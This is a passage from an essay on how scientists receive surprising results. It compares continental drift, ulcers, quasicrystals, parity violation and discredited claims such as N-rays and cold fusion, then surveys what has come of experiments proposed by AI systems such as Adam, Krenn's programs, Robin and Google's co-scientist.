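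The same doubts were much less reasonable by 1950, because McCarty had purified his enzyme and Hotchkiss had lowered the limit on how much protein could be present. Wyatt notes that when Mirsky argued at a meeting that year that the explanation was a protein impurity or a phage, he seemed unaware of Hotchkiss's work at his own institute. Sceptics have to keep up with attempts to answer their objections, even if they don't accept every new result.

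It is harder to defend the people who did nothing. Even someone who gave DNA only a 0.25 probability of being the genetic material had an excellent reason to study it, given how much depended on the answer. Chargaff started straight away, long before the evidence could have satisfied Mirsky. Stent later wondered what his career would have been like if in 1948, four years before the phage experiment, he had drawn the right conclusion from Avery's work. Delbrück thought chemistry would not explain how genes reproduce, which was a poor bet, as he could see in 1953 when the structure of DNA suggested the explanation.

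### How far one case can be stretched

The case suggests that competent scientists can reason well about a correct result and still doubt it for several years. Discoveries that bear on their background assumptions may do as much to change their minds as repeating the experiment. If an AI system proposed an experiment whose likely result most specialists thought impossible, it might therefore do well to also propose tests of the assumptions behind their view.

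We cannot tell from this case how often communities reject correct results, or for how long. Even in this case the delay varied from person to person. Chargaff was persuaded at once, many phage workers took eight years, and some textbook writers took more than fifteen. *Scientific Dissent*, an essay on how scientists receive premature claims, treats the recognition of DNA as quick compared with that of Darwin's theory of natural selection, which took many decades.

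Later testimony is unreliable too, because people's opinions of the 1944 paper changed as the evidence around it did. In 1968 Mirsky wrote that researchers had "conclusively" shown DNA to be the genetic material about 25 years earlier, when he had been the leading critic of that conclusion. Lederberg wrote excitedly about the paper in his diary in 1945. Stegenga found that Lederberg was still telling readers to note Mirsky's valid criticisms in 1956, but said in his Nobel lecture two years later that the transformation results "can only mean that DNA comprises the genes". A historian could cite Lederberg as an example of instant acceptance or of a delay of more than ten years.

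Historians also chose this case because they knew that Avery was right and that the discovery was important. Estimating how often scientists wrongly reject claims would require a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew which were correct. It would have to include claims like memory transfer and Stanley's protein virus as well as Avery's DNA.

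## How often do correct results wait, and what makes others quick?

Many biologists took about eight years to accept that genes consist of DNA. Geologists took about fifty to accept that continents move, and physicists gave up their belief in a basic symmetry of nature within weeks. All three results were correct and surprising, but some were much easier for other scientists to check.

### Continental drift, 1912 to the late 1960s

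In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, and similar rocks and fossils occur on continents now far apart. Geologists had explained the fossils by supposing that the earth shrinks as it cools, and that land between the continents had collapsed to form ocean floor. Oreskes's *Continental Drift* describes three problems with this theory that were known by the early twentieth century. The folds in the Alps and Appalachians would have required an impossible amount of shrinking, radioactivity turned out to heat the earth from inside, and gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material and so could not sink.

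The best objection to Wegener was that he had not identified a force strong enough to move the continents. He suggested the earth's rotation and the tides, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Wegener also wanted to test drift directly by measuring Greenland's longitude repeatedly. The test was sound, like Bacon's clock on a steeple, but the instruments were not good enough. Old surveys seemed to show Greenland moving west by ten metres or more a year, which was measurement error hundreds of times the true rate.

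Historians disagree about why the idea failed. Pellegrini (2019) quotes some who blame the lack of a convincing mechanism and of techniques for testing drift rigorously. Oreskes says the lack of a mechanism was not the reason. The British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the earth's mantle, which carry the continents. This is close to the modern explanation, and many geologists read and cited him, but Americans remained just as hostile. Oreskes thinks they objected partly to Wegener's method, since he seemed to have started with his answer and then looked for evidence. Drift also conflicted with a model of the floating crust whose predictions had been very precise across the United States, and it threatened the rule that geologists should interpret the past by the present.

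In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, suggested instead that narrow land bridges had risen between the continents and later sunk. They had no evidence for the bridges except the fossils they wanted to explain, yet the idea ended the debate in North America for two decades. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium were also too weak to justify rejecting every form of drift. Still, nobody could observe Holmes's currents, so they only partly answered the objection about forces.

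The evidence that changed geologists' minds came from the ocean floor. The American geologist Harry Hess had suggested that new floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Geophysicists also knew that the earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and that lava records the field's direction as it cools. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews put these ideas together and predicted magnetic stripes on the sea floor, in the same order on both sides of a ridge. If the floor moves at speed v, rock that formed t years ago should lie at a distance

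x = v × t

from the ridge. At four centimetres a year, for example, a reversal 700,000 years ago should appear 28 kilometres away on each side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea in the same year, and two journals turned his paper down.

Eos (2016) describes a meeting in New York in November 1966 at which three kinds of evidence agreed. Researchers had dated the reversals from volcanic rocks, then found the same sequence in sea-floor sediment and in the stripes. The most striking record, from the research ship *Eltanin*, was symmetrical about the ridge and went back more than ten million years. Walter Pitman, who presented it with a colleague, called it "this magic key" in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Walter Pitman and the Smoking Gun of Plate Tectonics*. Measurements of heat and earthquakes along the ridges also supported spreading. Even so, Science News reported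 in April 1967 that geologists were split over whether this was proof, according to its *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* (2017). By the early 1970s most of them accepted it.

### Ulcers, 1982 to 1994

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach tissue. He and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, then examined 100 patients who had come for stomach inspections. They found bacteria in 58 of them, including all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach. In 1982 they grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

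Most doctors blamed ulcers on too much acid and thought bacteria could not live in the stomach. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, though the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. In the 1950s, an American pathologist had searched more than a thousand stomach samples and found no such bacteria, probably because his stain did not show them well. The best objection to the idea that a bacterium caused ulcers was that many people carry it without having ulcers, so it might just be settling in tissue that something else had damaged.

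In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and soon had an inflamed stomach. This became the most famous part of the story, but he did not get an ulcer, so it did not settle whether the bacteria cause ulcers. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published a better test, a trial that randomly assigned 100 patients with duodenal ulcers to different drugs.

| | Ulcers that healed | Healed ulcers that came back within a year |
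|---|---|---|
| Bacteria gone | 92 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Bacteria still present | 61 per cent | 84 per cent |

This evidence was strong but not conclusive. The trial assigned drugs at random, but the patients whose bacteria disappeared might have differed in other ways from those whose bacteria remained. Other trials then gave similar results, and in 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

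The medical profession had better reasons for doubt before 1988 than people often suggest when they say it ignored the truth for years. The sceptics' main objection had no good answer until then, and trials had to follow patients for at least a year to see whether their ulcers came back. The six years after 1988 are harder to excuse, since patients were still taking acid-reducing drugs indefinitely for a disease that a short course of treatment could often cure.

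### Quasicrystals, 1982 to 1992

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman, a visitor at the US National Bureau of Standards, sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. They made a pattern of sharp spots in rings of ten. Crystallographers believed that only crystals produced sharp spots, and they defined a crystal as an arrangement of atoms that repeats at regular intervals. No such arrangement can have the fivefold symmetry that Shechtman's pattern implied.

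The proof that a flat repeating pattern can't have fivefold symmetry is short. Suppose that turning the pattern by an angle θ leaves it unchanged. If we measure along two directions in which the pattern repeats, we can write the turn as a table of four whole numbers. The two numbers on the table's diagonal add up to 2 cos θ whichever directions we use, so 2 cos θ must be a whole number. Turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees meet this condition, but a fifth of a turn does not, because 2 cos 72° is about 0.618.

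This theorem is correct, and Shechtman's result is consistent with it. The auxiliary hypothesis that only repeating arrangements make sharp spots was false. An arrangement can follow strict rules without ever repeating, and mathematicians had known of two-dimensional examples since the 1970s.

Shechtman's critics had a reasonable alternative explanation, twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and produce a pattern that looks fivefold. He had looked for twins in small areas of his sample and found none, but the head of his research group asked him to leave the group, and a journal rejected his first paper. *Physical Review Letters* published another version, written with three colleagues, in November 1984. Within weeks the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory of such non-repeating structures, which they named quasicrystals, and their predicted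 pattern matched his. Other laboratories soon made similar alloys.

Many crystallographers still did not accept the result because they trusted X-rays more than electrons, and the grains were too small for good X-ray work. In 1987 groups in France and Japan grew larger grains, and the X-ray patterns showed the same symmetry. The International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal in 1992. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, argued until he died in 1994 that twinning explained the patterns. He revised the details as new data came in, and one version needed a repeating unit of about a thousand atoms. By the time he died, most of his colleagues had stopped accepting his explanation.

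### Parity, 1956 to 1957

A process conserves parity if its mirror image could also happen in nature. Physicists had good evidence that the electromagnetic force and the strong force inside nuclei obey this rule. They assumed that the weak force, which causes the radioactive process called beta decay, obeys it as well. The trouble began with two particles, the theta and the tau, that had the same mass and lifetime and so looked like one particle. But the theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three. A pion has a parity of −1, and parities multiply, which gives

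theta: (−1)² = +1, tau: (−1)³ = −1.

The pions' motion could have changed the second figure, but studies of hundreds of tau decays had made that very unlikely. So if the weak force conserved parity, the theta and tau had to be different particles.

In the spring of 1956, two young theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee at Columbia University and Chen-Ning Yang at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, went through the evidence. They reported in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (Lee and Yang, 1956) that nobody had tested parity in weak decays. The many earlier experiments on beta decay would all have given the same results whether or not parity held.

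They proposed several experiments that would make a difference. In the best known, an experimenter lines up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei and counts the electrons that fly off at each angle θ to the spin. The number should be proportional to

1 + α cos θ.

A mirror can reverse the direction of the spin while leaving the direction of the electrons unchanged. If nature is mirror-symmetric, equal numbers of electrons must therefore leave along the spin and against it, and α must be exactly zero. A clear asymmetry would refute parity conservation in beta decay. A result of zero would show less, since α could be nonzero but too small to detect.

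Hardly anyone expected an asymmetry. Wolfgang Pauli wrote that he did not believe "the Lord is a weak left-hander", and Richard Feynman bet against it at 50 to 1, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022). In lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (2007), Yang recalled that most experimenters did not want to do the tests because they were difficult and would only confirm what everyone knew. Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia, did not expect parity to fail either, but she thought someone should test a fundamental law, and she dropped her other plans to do it.

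Expected information gain would have been a poor guide here. Feynman's odds imply a probability p of about 0.02 that parity fails. An experiment certain to reveal the answer removes all the uncertainty there is, which is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) = 0.14 bits,

compared with one bit when two theories are equally likely. A laboratory that ranked proposals by this figure alone would have put Lee and Yang's far down its list. The figure leaves out how much physicists would have to rethink if the unlikely answer turned out to be true.

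Wu recruited four low-temperature physicists from the National Bureau of Standards. They grew a thin layer containing radioactive cobalt on a crystal, cooled it almost to absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the nuclei. *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957) reports that more electrons came out against the nuclear spin than along it. The team used gamma rays from the nuclei as a separate measure of their alignment. As the crystal warmed over about six minutes, the alignment and the asymmetry faded together. To check whether the crystal's magnetism might be bending the electrons' paths, the team also attached some cobalt to the apparatus on a plastic disk, where it would not get cold enough to line up, and the large asymmetry disappeared.

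Wu had enough data by December. According to Time's *Death of a Law*, her colleagues at Columbia discussed her progress over a long lunch, where Lee asked Leon Lederman, "Why not try the mu mesons?" These particles, now called muons, form when pions decay, and then decay into electrons. If parity fails, their spins should already be lined up. Lederman, Richard Garwin and a student, Marcel Weinrich, stopped a beam of muons in a block of carbon and used a coil of wire to turn their spins past a fixed counter. The count rose and fell as the spins turned. They improvised part of the apparatus from a coffee can and sticky tape, and had their answer by six the next morning. In Chicago, Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi found the same effect with a different technique.

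On 17 January 1957 *The Harvard Crimson* reported that the parity law had "apparently been shattered" (*Professors Weigh Import of New Physics*). Four days later Pauli received all three experimental papers, and they convinced him. Franklin (*The Violation of Parity Conservation*, 2005) thinks any physicist who saw the results believed them, and calls this perhaps the clearest crucial experiment in the history of physics. Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize that year, but Wu never received one.

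### A proposer without a laboratory

Lee and Yang are the closest historical match to an AI system that can propose an experiment but not run one. Their paper contained everything a proposal for a crucial experiment needs, but someone else had to decide that the experiment was worth months of difficult work. Avery didn't depend on anyone else's decision in this way, and neither did Meselson and Stahl, who ran their own experiment to test other people's theories.

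Lee and Yang did not have the deep conviction that Sloan thought an AI system might lack. Yang says in the Hong Kong slides that they did not believe parity fails in any interaction, and that they turned to a different field after submitting the paper. Their proposal worked because it showed a gap in the evidence, which any physicist could confirm by rereading the old experiments.

The match is not perfect. Lee worked at the same university as Wu, who knew about the idea before the paper was finished, and both theorists "already carried high reputations" (Forman, *Parity*, 1982). They also proposed a handful of experiments rather than thousands. Even with these advantages, most experimenters turned them down.

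The same effect had already appeared almost thirty years earlier. In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues bounced electrons from radium off two gold targets in turn, and counted more on one side than on the other. Cox's student Carl Chase got a steadier result in 1930 with a better detector. Franklin argues that both experiments showed parity violation, although the published papers reverse the direction of the asymmetry, probably because the angles were mislabelled. Nobody, including Cox and Chase, understood what the results meant. Physicists were busy testing another prediction about scattered electrons. Some repeated the experiment with electrons from a hot wire, but the effect did not appear because those electrons do not come from a weak decay.

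The difference between thirty years and a few weeks had less to do with how visible the asymmetry was than with Lee and Yang's paper, in which they explained beforehand what an asymmetry would mean. Cox's unreliable counters gave people a reason for doubt, but Chase had largely fixed that problem.

### Three claims that deserved doubt

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint spark or a glowing screen. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed the prism meant to spread the rays out. In the darkened room, Blondlot's team kept reporting the same positions for the rays. The earlier confirmations had all depended on people judging faint changes in brightness that they expected to see.

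Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced in March 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. They had measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. But ordinary fusion of this kind releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, and Pons and Fleischmann reported only tens of thousands. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the gamma-ray signal the pair offered as evidence had the wrong shape. Some laboratories reported confirmations at first, but one withdrew its report of neutrons within days, after finding that its detector reacted to heat. Careful attempts elsewhere found nothing, and most physicists had rejected the claim by the summer.

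In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy had arrived 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. Their speed appeared to exceed that of light by about 25 parts in a million. Physicists compared this with a star about 168,000 light-years away that was seen to explode in 1987. If its neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion, they would have arrived about four years before its light, but they arrived only a few hours before. Those neutrinos had much less energy, so the comparison did not fully refute OPERA's result. The OPERA team had asked others to look for mistakes, and in early 2012 it found a loose cable that had delayed a timing signal. A second detector in the same laboratory then measured the neutrinos' speed and found that they were not faster than light.

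OPERA's result was six standard deviations from the speed of light, while Friedman and Telegdi's was only four from mirror symmetry. But OPERA's figure accounted only for errors the team had thought of, and a bad cable was not among them. Physicists were right to treat the two surprising results differently. Many experiments had tested the speed limit in many ways, whereas nobody had knowingly tested parity in weak decays, and by the time most physicists heard that parity was violated, they had results from different apparatus.

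### What went with speed

| | Time to broad acceptance | Could others repeat it cheaply? | Was there a theory ready? | When did a different method agree? | How direct was the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Weeks | Yes, for those with a suitable beam | A clear prediction, but no cause | Within days | A difference between two counts |
| Quasicrystals | About three years from publication | Yes | Within weeks | After three years | A visible pattern, with a rival explanation |
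| Ulcers | About twelve years | The bacteria yes, the cure no | Disputed | After six years | Patients had to be followed for a year |
| Continental drift | More than fifty years | No | Yes, but untestable | After about fifty years | A long chain of inference until the stripes |

Confirmation by a different method seems to have mattered most. In every case, acceptance spread soon after such confirmation, though doctors were slower than the others. More results from the same method mattered much less and could even mislead people, as the early confirmations of N-rays and cold fusion did.

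Cheap checks help in a different way, by letting scientists reach a verdict quickly whether or not the claim is correct. Cold fusion failed within months because hundreds of laboratories could afford to try it. If the experiment had needed a billion-dollar machine, people might have argued about it for decades. But the cost of a check depends on what equipment and data already exist. Garwin and Lederman needed one night because Columbia had a cyclotron, and geologists could test the prediction of magnetic stripes quickly because the US Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor since the war.

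A known mechanism mattered less than people often suppose. Physicists accepted the failure of parity without knowing why the weak force differs from the others, and Holmes's mechanism did little to get continental drift accepted. Judging by Cox and Chase, having a theory of what a result would mean seems to matter more.

The effect of a result's directness is harder to assess. Shechtman's pattern was plain to see, but critics could still explain it by twinning. Directness probably helps most when the result also leaves no plausible rival explanation, as with Wu's electrons. These conclusions are suggestive at best, because they rest on four cases chosen for their fame and judged by people who know how they ended.

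### Does science wait for funerals?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested this by checking which of 67 British scientists, all adults when *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859, had accepted by 1869 that species evolve. The holdouts were older on average, but age accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older earth scientists had tended to accept plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, perhaps because established scientists risk less by backing a disputed idea.

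*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a larger study of ordinary research, found a pattern closer to Planck's idea. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. That increase was about 38 per cent for papers that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent.

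Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. The stars had not obviously kept them out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the main government funding panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a famous figure. The newcomers mostly did not overturn what the subfield believed. The study therefore shows that eminent people affect who works on a problem and which ideas they bring, but not that anyone had been rejecting correct results.

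### Papers that people discover late

Researchers also study delay by looking for "sleeping beauties", papers that hardly anyone cites for years and that then become popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this in 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual number of citations from the line's value and divided the result by the actual number, or by one if there were no citations. The sum of these figures is the paper's "beauty coefficient".

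If nobody cites a paper for twenty years and it then gets 40 citations in a year, the line rises by two citations a year, so the coefficient is 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 380. If the same peak comes after five years, the coefficient is 80. The first paper would have ranked among the top thousand of the 22 million papers.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, because delays vary continuously from short ones, which are common, to long ones, which are rare. For about 80 per cent of the top thousand sleeping beauties, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Citations of one of them, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, rose sharply in 2002. The paper introduced a method for summarising data that became far more useful once people had computers and large data sets.

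Pearson's paper shows why these figures are a poor measure of rejection. Nobody had to be persuaded that his mathematics was right, and people cited it when they needed it. Avery's paper, by contrast, would barely count as a sleeping beauty, because other scientists cited it hundreds of times even while many of them doubted it.

Some late recognition may also be due to chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists pick references partly at random, and some papers get little notice for ten years before they become popular. Ke and colleagues tried two simple models of citation on physics papers, and neither produced delays as extreme as the real ones. Chance may therefore explain many of the shorter delays, but probably not the longest.

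### The cases nobody knows about

We can't tell from any of this how often communities reject correct results. We know about Wegener, Marshall and Shechtman because other people eventually agreed with them. A correct result that never won acceptance still looks like a mistake or an unexplained oddity, so historians can't list it as a neglected discovery.

Cox and Chase's results nearly disappeared in this way. Physicists discovered independently of their papers that parity fails, and Lee Grodzins noticed only afterwards what the old experiments had found. Other anomalies may still be forgotten because nobody has yet made the discovery that would lead someone to recognise them.

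The citation studies have the same gap. Ke and colleagues started with about 35 million papers and left out nearly 13 million that nobody had cited. Most of these are probably unimportant, but any correct result that everyone ignored would be among them. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports an earlier finding by van Raan that the longer a paper has been deeply neglected, the less likely it is to start attracting citations. This could be because good papers get noticed early, or because people seldom look at old ones.

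We also cannot identify the wrong results that everyone still believes. N-rays and cold fusion count as successes of scepticism because somebody exposed the errors. Comparing famous cases of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted results therefore cannot show whether scientists are generally too sceptical or too trusting.

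## What has become of the experiments AI systems have proposed so far?

Lee and Yang proposed a crucial experiment but needed others to run it. AI systems have been in the same position for some time, and people have now run quite a few of the experiments they proposed. None has settled a major scientific dispute, but the people using the systems were mostly not trying to settle one. They wanted a better instrument, a drug or an unusual enzyme. The oldest system discussed here proposed the experiments that came closest to being crucial, though the questions they settled were tiny.

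### Adam's growth tests

Biochemists knew that yeast must have enzymes for certain chemical reactions it carries out, but they didn't know which genes code for those enzymes. King's group gave the robot Adam a logical model of yeast metabolism, a database of genes from other organisms, and a freezer full of yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Adam searched for yeast genes that resembled genes known to code for those enzymes in other organisms, and each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene codes for the same enzyme.

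Every test measured how well yeast grew. Suppose yeast makes an essential nutrient in three steps, A → B → C → D, and a certain gene controls either the first step or the second. Adam could add B to the food of a strain that lacks the gene. The cells will grow if the gene controls the first step, because they can carry on from B, but not if it controls the second. This is a small crucial experiment, and it relies on the auxiliary hypothesis that the cells can absorb B.

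Some tests narrow down the hypotheses faster than others. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a test in which four predict growth has an expected information gain of one bit, and three such tests are enough to find the right hypothesis. If only one of the eight predicts growth, the expected gain is 0.54 bits, and finding the right hypothesis with tests of this kind could take seven. The robot considered both the expected information gain and the price of the chemicals when choosing tests. In "Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist" (2004), King's group reported that this strategy did about as well as human volunteers and cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

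"The Automation of Science" (2009) reported the main results. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Each test allowed a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, so one of the 20 might have passed by luck. The researchers checked some of the conclusions by hand, using purified proteins. They also searched the literature and found that others had already established six of the hypotheses, but Adam's database didn't include them.

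Some people questioned the importance of these findings, though few doubted they were correct. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams wrote to *Science* that machines might contribute to normal science, but that they saw no way for one to bring about a scientific revolution. This was a fair description of Adam, which could choose only which strain to grow and what to feed it.

### Krenn's quantum experiments

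Mario Krenn's programs have more freedom. He wrote the first, Melvin, as a doctoral student in Vienna, to find ways of producing complicated entangled states of light. Measurements on entangled photons agree in ways that separate descriptions of each photon cannot explain. Melvin had a list of optics laboratory parts, such as mirrors, beam splitters, holograms and crystals that turn one photon into two. It combined them at random, calculated the resulting state, and compared it with the one Krenn wanted. When a design worked, it removed parts that made no difference and kept useful combinations as new building blocks.

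The design that Melvin found overnight, and that physicists took four years to get working, was for a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state of three photons, each with three possible levels instead of the usual two. Simpler GHZ states had already served in a real crucial experiment. A physicist can measure each of three photons in one of two ways, X or Y, and gets +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics predicts that measuring X on one photon and Y on the other two always gives results whose product is −1. If the photons had carried fixed values all along, the three such products could be multiplied together. Each Y value would appear twice and cancel, which leaves

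X₁ × X₂ × X₃ = (−1)³ = −1.

Quantum mechanics predicts +1, and in 2000 Anton Zeilinger's group, which Krenn later joined, found a result that agreed with this prediction within experimental error. People devised that test, while Melvin only had to produce a more complex state of the same family.

Another of the program's designs looked impossible to Krenn, who told *Scientific American* in 2021 that he first thought the program had a bug. The design lines up two crystals so that photons from the first travel along exactly the same paths as photons from the second. If a pair of photons arrives and nobody can tell, even in principle, which crystal it came from, the two possibilities combine into one entangled state. Leonard Mandel's group had used a similar arrangement in 1991, but most people had forgotten that it might be useful. Krenn and his colleagues understood the design within months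 and published the general principle under the name "path identity".

This led to a better way to search. In Krenn's later programs, Theseus and PyTheus, a design is a graph. Each point stands for a detector, each line for a source that sends one photon to each of two detectors, and the colour of a line for the photons' level. All the detectors fire together only if the active lines pair them off with none left over. For any outcome,

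amplitude = sum, over all such pairings, of the product of the strengths of their lines,

and the probability is proportional to the square of the amplitude's size.

Four detectors, a, b, c and d, can be paired in three ways: ab with cd, ac with bd, and ad with bc. If the lines of the first pairing are red, those of the second blue and those of the third green, then the four photons are all red, all blue or all green, which is a four-photon GHZ state with three levels. The program starts with every possible line, adjusts their strengths until the result is close to the target, and deletes lines as long as the design still works. A physicist can often understand the design that remains, which is harder with a random arrangement of mirrors.

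One PyTheus design entangles two photons that have never interacted. The standard method starts with two entangled pairs and makes a special joint measurement on one photon from each, but the new design needs neither the entangled pairs nor that measurement. Xiao-Song Ma's group in Nanjing built the experiment and reported in "Entangling Independent Particles by Path Identity" (2024), co-authored with Krenn and Zeilinger, that it worked.

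This is probably the closest that Krenn's programs have come to a crucial experiment, since the result contradicted a long-standing belief about what entanglement requires. But physicists held that belief out of habit, and it did not compete with quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics predicted the result, and anyone who had thought of the design could have calculated it, so physicists would have blamed the apparatus if the experiment had failed.

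### Detectors that exist only on paper

Krenn used a similar search with Rana Adhikari, a physicist who works on the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, and Yehonathan Drori. Their program started from a large grid of possible mirrors, lasers and other parts, with many adjustable settings. A simulator calculated how much noise would obscure the signal, and the program changed the settings to reduce it. "Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors" (2025) presents 50 designs that beat the best human plan for a next-generation detector on some kind of signal. The best would let astronomers survey a volume of space up to 50 times as large, which means seeing about 3.7 times as far.

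Some designs still puzzled the physicists after six months, but they made sense of at least one. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2025 that this design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring on its way to the detector. Adhikari's team recognised this as a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari thought that LIGO could have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the method.

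A specialist who had spent his career on the instrument took the proposals seriously, but nobody has built one of these detectors. He had reason to believe in a design the search produced because he could check it in a simulator he already trusted. Building it would still take money and years of engineering. A small part of a design, such as the ring, may well get built first, since a team can try that on a laboratory bench.

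### A hypothesis that a laboratory had already tested

Google's AI co-scientist uses several copies of a language model to generate hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament of pairwise debates. Its best-known success concerns short stretches of DNA that move between bacteria inside particles resembling viruses. This DNA contains genes for the particle's head but not for its tail, which the particle needs to attach to a cell. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had been trying to find out how identical stretches end up in quite different species of bacteria.

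Their unpublished experiments had shown that the heads can join up with tails from many different phages, and that the tail determines which species the particle can enter. They gave the co-scientist a short description of the problem, and two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses, with theirs first. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

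The result seemed less surprising once people looked at earlier publications. The same laboratory had stated in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements take phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* pointed this out in 2025, and Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published already, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. Anyone who knew that the elements take tails, and that tails determine which bacteria a phage can infect, needed only one more step to guess that they take tails from the phages of several species.

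How impressive this is depends on how hard that step was. If it was obvious, a system that only rearranges what it has read would have found it too, and the match is little evidence that the system can do anything more original. But steps often look obvious only in hindsight, and the laboratory had needed years of work to establish the answer. The case also became public because the hypothesis matched, so we would need to know how often laboratories with unpublished results have tried the same thing without getting a match.

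This was an unusually clean test of the co-scientist in one respect, because Penadés and Costa knew the right answer beforehand and nobody could adjust the standard of success after seeing the output. It added little to biology, because researchers had already done the decisive experiments without needing the proposal. Penadés found one of the other four hypotheses more useful. His group had never thought of it and began to work on it.

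### Robin and other searches for molecules

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, asked its system Robin to work on a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, rather than answer a question. People with the disease slowly lose the centre of their vision as a layer of cells behind the retina fails. One job of the layer's cells is to swallow worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells next to them. After searching the literature, Robin proposed looking for a drug that would make the layer's cells swallow more of this material, and suggested a way to measure this in a dish.

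FutureHouse's scientists turned Robin's outlines into detailed procedures and did the laboratory work. They tested ten of the drugs it suggested, and Robin's data-analysis program picked out Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the drug affects. The treated cells made more of a pump that removes fats, which may be part of how the drug works. In a second round, Robin suggested ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, and it worked better than Y-27632.

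That is a real result, and the follow-up on genes was a sensible next step, but a treatment is still a long way off. Biologists already used Y-27632 to help the same type of cell grow in culture, so it was an informed guess. The experiment also didn't show what causes the disease. Suppose one theory is that the disease comes from a failure to clear away debris, and another is that it comes from inflammation. Under either theory, a drug could speed up swallowing by cells in a dish, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Giving ripasudil to patients would tell us more, but such a trial would take years because the disease progresses slowly.

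*Nature* published papers on Robin and the co-scientist in May 2026. The accompanying commentary, *AI systems devise hypotheses and ways to test them*, described both systems as steps towards a laboratory cycle that involves AI throughout. King is less enthusiastic and lists the lack of a fully automated physical loop as a main limitation of both.

Other systems have looked for molecules without proposing any theory of disease. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that the company's models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, and that 22 to 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. Two outside laboratories tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. James Zou's group at Stanford set up a "Virtual Lab" of AI agents that planned how to design small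 antibodies against new coronavirus variants. Pak, a protein scientist who worked with the group, says in Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* that the plan was creative but "wasn't outrageous or nonsensical".

Specialists can accept results like these quite easily. A test can show whether a protein binds to its target, and a chemist who finds that it does need not give up any beliefs. Pak's remark also shows how different this is from parity, where the key proposal did seem outrageous to some of the best physicists of the time.

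### Anthropic's 950 agents

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in phages. People chose the broad subject, reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). The company says its scientists otherwise gave only high-level direction before the laboratory work. About 950 agents ran for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 (Recul, *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?*, 2026).

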